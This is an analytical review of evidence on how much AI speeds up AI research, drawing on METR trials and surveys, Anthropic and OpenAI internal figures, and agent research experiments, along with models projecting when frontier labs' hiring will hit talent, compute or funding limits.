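### Trials and surveys of people who use AI

The best-known controlled trial is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust later self-reports.

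METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI among the ten developers returning from the first trial and 4 per cent less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. The missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

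METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. When asked about speed, the median respondent reported a threefold gain. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but the dashboard may not improve the project much.

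All these figures are self-reported, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample also included engineers, founders and academics, so its median is only a loose guide to frontier laboratories.

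### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic uses a scale devised by Epoch AI to measure how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

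Anthropic estimated from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

These percentages describe how Anthropic's staff work and can't be converted directly into a gain in output. If the tasks that Claude leads had previously taken 26 per cent of staff time, and supervising Claude took no time, staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. AI help with the other tasks would add to that. But Claude's work on any tasks that nobody would have done without AI freed no staff time.

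Anthropic's other figures are more impressive but harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey in which staff reported roughly a fourfold productivity gain, but they think this is very likely an overestimate. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack. Lines of code added per engineer per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. AI can easily write longer code than a person would, so this is weak evidence of how many useful improvements the engineers made.

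OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks.

OpenAI's agents also run for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers, according to Mink's *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Anthropic's ratio was 19 to 1 in August. Anthropic is unlikely to have had six times as much useful AI labour per person, so the companies probably count agents' hours differently or use agents for different work.

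Spending may be a better guide, since a company has some reason to stop paying for agents that achieve nothing. The median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from OpenAI's report reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). At that rate, spending would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. It began to climb steeply in late July, when Willison guesses that staff gained access to a new model. Some of this spending may be experimentation that won't last.

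### Whether AI can exercise research judgement

Most tests of AI research ability use tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to see whether the agents could handle a whole project. One submission was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data have changed so much that a model may no longer work well on them.

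For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper on a scale from 1 to 6, as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did well at the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

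The agents' initial hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the original authors' first ideas, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their budget for AI models. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

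Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way. The study did not compare the AI with a person who had only six days. But nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

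It is also unclear how much a frontier laboratory depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks with a fixed target on which agents reportedly beat people. One of these, reducing the time needed to train a small language model, bears directly on algorithmic efficiency. If most progress comes from many small improvements of this kind, AI could replace a lot of human research labour even if it lacks good judgement about which questions to ask. Such automation would help much less if most progress comes from rare advances like the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues note that agents may quickly reach diminishing returns when they optimise algorithms on their own.

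Anthropic's evidence on judgement is more favourable. The company compared the choices that people and Claude made at decision points in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems can sometimes be more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

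These results are compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, because choosing a good next step is easier than noticing after several days that the whole approach is wrong. An agent that makes slightly better individual choices than a person may still waste a week if it never reconsiders its plan.

AI may also be able to learn judgement. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The reviewers were right to criticise both papers, but the experiment included no good paper to test whether they would praise one. Training would be harder for research whose value becomes clear only in a large model months later, because feedback would be slow and expensive.

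### The test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has become useful enough for progress to speed up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In simplified notation, their condition is

r · u · s > 1

The first term, *r*, is the returns to research, which they put at 1. The second, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one ECI point. The third, *s*, is how strongly better algorithms raise the score. Its estimated value of 6.5 means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. With these values, *u* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

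At that threshold, tripling efficiency produces models that triple research effort, which is just enough to triple efficiency again in the same time. If each point adds only 9 per cent, research effort grows about 1.9-fold, and the next tripling takes longer.

The 9 per cent is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual gain. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and made them four times as productive by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

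The fourfold gain is the weakest number in this calculation, since it comes from Anthropic's poll of its own staff. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, each point added only about 4 per cent. The estimate also treats engineers' productivity as total research effort, which also includes the compute used for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

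The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points and four times as productive by the sixteenth, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last eight would be 13 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

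The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 8 per cent if *r* is 2, in which case the estimated 9 per cent would be enough, and rises to 22 per cent if *r* is 0.7. The value of *s* comes from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, on the assumption that better algorithms raise scores in the same way as more compute. If some algorithms work well only in larger training runs, they would raise scores less when compute stayed fixed, and the threshold would be higher.

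Another way to estimate *u* is to multiply γ by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. That share is unknown, but if it were a fifth, a γ between 0.15 and 0.3 would give a gain of only 3 to 6 per cent per point. Even if it were half, *u* would reach 15 per cent only at the top of the range for γ. This method depends on old data and assumes that laboratories spend efficiently, but it does not support the idea that they have already passed the threshold.

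### Making up for slower hiring

To keep progress going when human hiring slows, AI only has to replace the missing growth in human labour, and compute can keep growing in the meantime. Self-sustaining acceleration requires more, because AI would have to drive faster progress while all outside inputs stay fixed.

The staff of the three largest laboratories grew about 1.6-fold in the year to March 2026. If researcher numbers had been growing at that rate and then stopped growing, AI would have to make each researcher 1.6 times as productive as the year before to replace the lost growth. Todd's estimate that effective compute grows twelvefold a year implies that ECI scores rise by about 16 points a year. Each point would then have to raise researchers' productivity by about 3 per cent, which is less than the 9 per cent estimate and the 4 per cent implied by a twofold total gain.

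The requirement is harder to meet if training compute also stops growing. Threefold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would then raise scores by only about seven points a year, so each point would have to add about 7 per cent. The estimate based on Anthropic's poll would still meet that requirement, but the one based on METR's survey would not.

A one-time productivity gain, even a large one, can replace staff growth only for a limited time. A fourfold gain is equivalent to about three years of staff growth at 1.6-fold a year. After that, AI would have to raise researchers' productivity again. In the coding example, where the gain can never exceed twofold, AI could replace only about a year and a half of growth before progress depended entirely on judgement and experiment design.

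METR's respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. The value rose about 1.5-fold in the first year, almost as much as laboratory staff grew, but was expected to rise only 1.25-fold in the second. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that AI assistance could have replaced most of a year's staff growth up to March 2026 but could replace less than half of it the year after. However, METR could do little to check these estimates, and most of the respondents don't work at frontier laboratories.

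The current pace of progress may also already include AI's contribution. If laboratories now depend on both rapid hiring and better AI tools, a halt in hiring would slow progress unless the tools started improving researchers' productivity faster than they do today. The calculations above show what would be needed, beyond AI's current contribution, to replace the growth in staff.

### How fast AI labour could grow

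MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human hiring will matter little once AI can do almost all the cognitive work of research. They estimate that AI research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent a year for human researchers. They call this 600 times faster, since 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400 per cent.

The 4 per cent figure covers researchers in every field of science and technology. Staff numbers at the three largest AI laboratories grow by 60 per cent a year, but AI research effort would still grow 40 times faster than that.

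The 25-fold figure is the product of two yearly increases. The computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, and each unit of it can run ten times as many copies of equal ability as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the share of this computing power used for research stays constant and that research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies. They think the result is probably too low, because laboratories could also use better training to make each AI researcher more capable.

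The tenfold gain in efficiency is open to question. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it by noting that the price of reaching a certain benchmark score fell 500-fold in under three years, but prices also depend on competition and profit margins. They also argue that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes models of the same ability about ten times cheaper to run. However, they write in a footnote that halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. By that rule, efficiency grows only about 3.2-fold a year, and AI research effort grows about eightfold.

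In their conservative scenario, training compute stops growing and AI research effort grows fivefold a year, which is still far faster than any laboratory could keep hiring people. The AI workforce could also start out large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

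If AI labour can fully replace human labour, a high growth rate can make it important very suddenly. Suppose AI labour starts at 1 per cent of human research labour and grows 25-fold a year. It would reach 25 per cent after one year and more than six times the human total after two. But if AI could do only the coding in the earlier example, the same growth would at most double the number of finished projects.

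MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. They base this partly on rapidly improving benchmark scores, though they acknowledge that benchmarks leave out much of what researchers do. Their comparison is a strong argument that a shortage of people would hardly matter after that point, but much weaker evidence that AI will reach that point before the shortage begins.

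## Projections: when workforce growth slows and what follows

If the number of researchers kept growing as fast as the staff of the three largest laboratories, the workforce would use up a talent pool ten times its present size in about five years. Two forecasts date a slowdown in hiring, one to 2029 and the other to the early 2030s. Most forecasters expect chips or money to become scarce before people do, and some expect AI to be doing most of the research by then.

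### How long a talent pool lasts

A workforce that keeps doubling uses up its talent pool after

T = d · log2(P/N)

*P* is the number of people in the pool, *N* is the number already doing the research, and *d* is the time the workforce takes to double. The logarithm is the number of times the workforce can double. If the pool is eight times as large as the workforce, the workforce can double three times, which takes six years at one doubling every two years.

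| Size of the pool | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the workforce | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 100 times the workforce | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |

A tenfold error in the size of the pool moves the date by 3.3 doubling times. An error in the doubling time can matter just as much. If staff double every two years instead of every year, every date in the table is twice as far away. Only the ratio of *P* to *N* counts, so miscounting today's researchers moves the date as much as miscounting the pool by the same factor.

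Staff at the three largest laboratories recently grew 1.6-fold a year. If there are 10,000 frontier researchers in late 2026 and their number grows at that rate, they would exhaust the pool of 93,000 AI authors and inventors with a doctorate in the United States by mid-2031. They would exhaust the pool of all 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries by early 2035.

The talent pool can also grow, but this delays its exhaustion much more if the workforce grows slowly. Suppose the pool grows by 8.5 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of new computer science doctorates in North America. A pool that starts at ten times the size of the workforce would then last 3.8 years instead of 3.3 if the workforce doubles every year, and 15 years instead of 10 if it doubles every three years.

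Growth would slow before the pool was empty, because the last doubling would mean hiring half of everyone in it. If the growth rate instead falls in proportion to the share of the pool already hired, it will be half its unrestricted rate when laboratories employ half the pool. With a pool initially ten times the workforce, the growth rate would be 25% below the unrestricted rate after 1.6 doubling times and 50% below it after 3.2. The formula therefore gives a better estimate of when growth will have halved than of when it will stop.

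Todd's essay for 80,000 Hours forecasts that workforce growth will start to slow in the early 2030s, and the formula also gives the pool size that would fit this forecast. If growth halves between late 2031 and late 2033, and staff double every year and a half until hiring gets harder, the pool must be about 10 to 27 times today's workforce. With 10,000 researchers now, that is 100,000 to 270,000 people, which is between the two counts above. Todd's date is reasonable but sensitive to the pace of hiring. If staff doubled every year instead, the pool would have to be 32 to 128 times today's workforce.

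### Extrapolating headcounts to 2033

Another approach is to extend each laboratory's growth and see when the numbers become impossible. The growth rates that drew heavily on market research in 2025 lead to these headcounts:

| | Growth per year | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0x | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million |
| Anthropic | 2.4x | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million |
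| Google DeepMind | 1.4x | 11,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |

The totals for 2033 are enormous but have precedents, since Walmart employs about 2.1 million people and Amazon about 1.6 million. The three laboratories together would employ about two-thirds as many people as the American technology industry does now. One could conclude that companies will run short of particular skills but will not reach a hard limit on hiring before 2033.

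That conclusion is much weaker for researchers than for employees in general. In March 2026, research made up 7 per cent of job openings at OpenAI and 12 per cent at Anthropic. If the same shares applied to their staff in 2033, the two companies would have about 410,000 researchers, or nearly four-fifths of the AI authors and inventors in the 21-country count. They would have to hire people who have never worked in AI, and few rivals or universities could keep their own staff.

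The conclusion also depends on which growth rates are extended. Company statements and press reports from the same period implied 1.7-fold growth at OpenAI and threefold growth at Anthropic. At those rates, OpenAI would have only 180,000 employees in 2033, but Anthropic would have 9.4 million. The entire American technology industry employs 6.4 million, so Anthropic's growth would clearly have to slow before then.

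OpenAI has already fallen behind the extrapolation, which implies more than 10,000 employees in March 2026. The press reported about 4,500 that month. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, close to the implied 5,700.

Projecting each company's growth separately also makes the fastest-growing company dominate the total. Combined staff would grow about 2.2-fold a year between 2030 and 2033, compared with 1.6-fold recently, although there is no sign in the data that hiring across the companies is about to speed up. Projecting the combined total at 1.6-fold a year gives about 120,000 employees in July 2030 and 490,000 in July 2033, compared with 400,000 and 4.3 million when each company is projected separately.

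Budgets are another obstacle. At an illustrative $500,000 per employee, the 4.2 million people at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2033 would cost $2.1 trillion a year. Todd puts frontier AI's current revenue at about $100 billion a year. He calculates that it would reach $10 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing at recent rates, which would easily cover the pay. But he thinks AI systems earning that much could probably do most remote work, in which case companies would have little reason to hire millions of people.

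If investment is extrapolated in the same way, money runs out before people do. By September 2025 OpenAI had raised about $62 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $22 billion, and these totals were growing 2.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, the three companies would have raised the equivalent of over 60 per cent of American venture capital by mid-2027, and more than all the wealth in the world by mid-2033. Revenue can replace investors' money, so the companies won't necessarily run short in 2027, but they can't keep increasing their spending at this pace into the 2030s unless AI itself produces a great deal of new wealth.

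### How formal models treat human labour

None of the main forecasting models calculates when the talent pool will run out. Each either takes the number of researchers over time as an input or leaves it out.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the most detailed of these models. Human and AI coders together produce coding labour, but because of a duplication penalty, ten times as many coders produce only about three times as much. The model combines coding labour with experiment compute as slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87. It multiplies the result by "research taste", the ability to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from them.

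This model uses a series of assumed values for human labour rather than a single fixed growth rate. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its forecast has compute and human labour growing more slowly in later years. The developers don't say whether recruiting or another limit they name would slow growth first.

The effect on the forecast is modest. With median settings, an earlier version of the model predicted AI that could outperform the best human coders by January 2027, and the new version predicted it for December 2031. Slower growth in compute and labour combined accounts for about one year of that five-year delay. Weaker effects of AI assistance account for two years, the addition of experiment compute for one, and updates to other settings for the rest.

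The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped develop them, changed his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Thomas Kwa built a simpler model with 8 parameters instead of 33, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has an explicit assumption about hiring. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10 per cent a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth then falls from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency, *L* for human researchers and *K* for compute, the main equation is

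dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · K^ζ · A^(1−β)

The new element, *f*, is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI has automated half of all tasks, each remaining one gets twice as many people. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) measure how much labour and compute contribute. Kwa assumes that labour accounts for 12 to 35 per cent of their combined effect.

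The hiring slowdown would therefore have a fairly mild effect. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges and with no further automation, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 3.4-fold a year if labour and compute kept growing at their pre-2029 rates. If only labour growth fell to 10 per cent, the yearly gain would fall to 2.8-fold. If compute growth also slowed to twofold, the gain would fall to 2.1-fold.

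METR uses this model to predict that AI will have automated 99 per cent of AI research and development in 2032, three years after human hiring slows. The prediction depends most on how fast research gets harder and how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses and says he built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours. The model probably can't be checked against earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

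Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, leave human labour out of their main model. They forecast AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. In their model, training compute extends the time horizon directly, and experiment compute extends it by improving algorithms. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

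Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, although the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

An appendix adds human labour to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small partly because much of the growth in time horizons comes directly from larger training runs. In algorithm research, the appendix gives labour two-thirds of the weight. If experiment compute grows fourfold a year, staff growth accounts for about 41 per cent of algorithmic progress and 14 per cent of the growth in time horizons.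 If staff numbers stopped growing, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would eventually fall from about 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold.

Whitfill et al. and METR therefore disagree about labour's share of research effort by a factor of roughly two to six. Efficiency measurements and spending records don't settle this share, and the models can't either, because their developers had to choose its value.

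### What becomes scarce first

Growth in compute may already be slowing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that the world's AI compute has historically grown 3.4-fold a year but now grows about 2.2-fold, and projects that growth will fall to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the combined computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

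Todd also considers chips the larger problem. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so their production can't keep growing for long by displacing phone chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Even at full capacity, it might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow 20 per cent a year from 2029. If chips also became 30 per cent more efficient each year, compute would grow about 50 per cent a year. Very high AI revenue could pay for more factories, though, so Todd doesn't treat this limit as fixed.

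Growth could slow even if funding doesn't run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors who face costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will expand in steps, waiting to see what each step earns. Larger projects also take longer to build, and in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker expects this to bring growth below fivefold a year within two years. Epoch AI's more optimistic *AI 2030* argues that current trends in compute, investment and energy can feasibly continue until 2030, but it lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

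| Source | Growth in human research labour | What limits growth first |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Slows in the early 2030s | Chips and power, after 2028 |
| METR | Doubles yearly until 2029, then 10 per cent a year | Labour and compute both slow from 2029 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Slows gradually | No order given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | None in the main model, 1.6-fold a year in the appendix | Spending on compute, from about 2028 |
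| Europe 2031 | Not included | Chips, already |
| Epoch AI | Not included | Investors' caution and long building times |

None of these sources predicts that human labour will run short before anything else. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of them don't forecast human labour in their main analysis and so couldn't have reached that result. Only Kwa projects that labour growth will initially fall more than compute growth, and he gives no reason for choosing 2029.

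### Whether two years of progress would take five to seven

Todd estimates that progress that takes two years at the recent pace would take three to five years if compute growth slowed to 50 per cent a year, and five to seven if workforce growth also slowed dramatically. He doesn't show a calculation for either range, but a rough check is possible.

He puts recent growth in effective compute at twelvefold a year, or 144-fold in two years. If compute grew by 50 per cent a year and algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, the same increase would take 3.3 years. But slower compute growth would also mean fewer experiments, so efficiency would grow more slowly too. With compute growing by 50 per cent a year, efficiency would have to rise about 1.8-fold a year to reach 144-fold in five years, or about 1.36-fold a year to reach it in seven.

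Whether such gains are likely depends on *r*, the returns to research. Suppose that people and experiment compute each make up half of research effort, and that compute grows by 50 per cent a year. Once efficiency growth has settled at its new rate, a 144-fold increase in effective compute would take this long:

| Growth of the workforce | If *r* is 1 | If *r* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year, as at the three laboratories | 5.9 years | 3.9 years |
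| Doubling every three years | 6.9 years | 4.8 years |
| None | 8.2 years | 6.1 years |

Todd's ranges are plausible but slightly optimistic if *r* is close to 1. Progress would be faster than this in the first years after a slowdown, because efficiency growth takes time to fall.

The table also shows that the workforce accounts for little of the delay. Slower compute growth alone lengthens two years to between four and six. Slowing workforce growth to one doubling every three years adds about one more year, and freezing the workforce adds a little over two. Todd's estimate adds two years for a slower workforce, so it fits a near-freeze in hiring better than a moderate slowdown.

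These results assume that compute can partly replace people. If it can't, a hiring slowdown would probably matter even less, because compute is likely to be the scarcer input once its growth has slowed to 50 per cent a year.

### With and without AI labour

The calculations above leave out any increase in how much AI helps researchers. If there is no increase, both slowdowns would take full effect. In Todd's "long" scenario, which is close to this, AI becomes very good at clearly defined tasks but can't do the open-ended work that research requires, so people remain the bottleneck and AI revenue eventually stops growing. Investment would then be harder to justify, and companies might stop hiring researchers before they ran out of candidates.

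Todd very roughly estimates a 40 per cent chance of a "fast" scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within a few years, and a 30 per cent chance of a "medium" one, in which progress slows after 2029 but transformative AI still arrives before 2036. The remaining 30 per cent covers the "long" scenario and everything else. He adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, so readers can infer little from them except that he takes all the scenarios seriously.

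If AI automates more research tasks each year, it can make up for some of the slowdown in hiring. In METR's model, labour growth falls from twofold to 1.1-fold a year in 2029. To fill the gap, automation would have to make researchers about 1.8 times as productive each year as the year before. If AI had automated half of all research tasks when hiring slowed, it would need to automate 73 per cent a year later, 85 per cent after two years and 92 per cent after three.

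Kwa assumes that moving from 50 to 73 per cent takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. At his starting rates, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, so this step would take 7 to 20 months. Nobody has measured the actual compute multiple, so AI could fill the gap in full or fall well short of it.

The model also treats coding and research judgement as one skill. If AI automated all the coding but little of the judgement, *f* would stop rising and the shortage would return.

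Hiring would stop mattering if AI could do all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Todd thinks this could fit three to five years of progress into less than one year.

Compute would still limit what those researchers could do. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better automated coding helps less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then has to come mainly from better research taste. With one developer's settings, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last in 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. Ending the shortage of researchers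 would therefore not guarantee that progress kept accelerating.

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or governments or companies deliberately slow it. He uses "wall" to mean that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better model design, and laboratories find nothing new worth spending on. His own model includes slower growth in labour and compute, so he doesn't think a shortage of human researchers alone would cause such a wall.

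The effect of a hiring slowdown depends heavily on whether AI can take over the work first. If Kokotajlo's median date of mid-2028 is right, AI will take over coding before hiring slows on either Kwa's or Todd's schedule. If AI's research judgement improves much more slowly, the shortage could last for years, and more distant advances would be delayed more. Whitfill and colleagues find this pattern when compute growth slows. Under OpenAI's spending projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time is delayed from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time is delayed by seven years. Their dates are probably too late, because time horizons have been doubling every four months since 2024 instead of every seven, but a hiring slowdown would have the same uneven effect. With an *r* of 1 and slow compute growth, if the workforce doubled only every three years, an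 advance that is two years away at today's pace would be delayed by about one year, and an advance that is six years away by about three.
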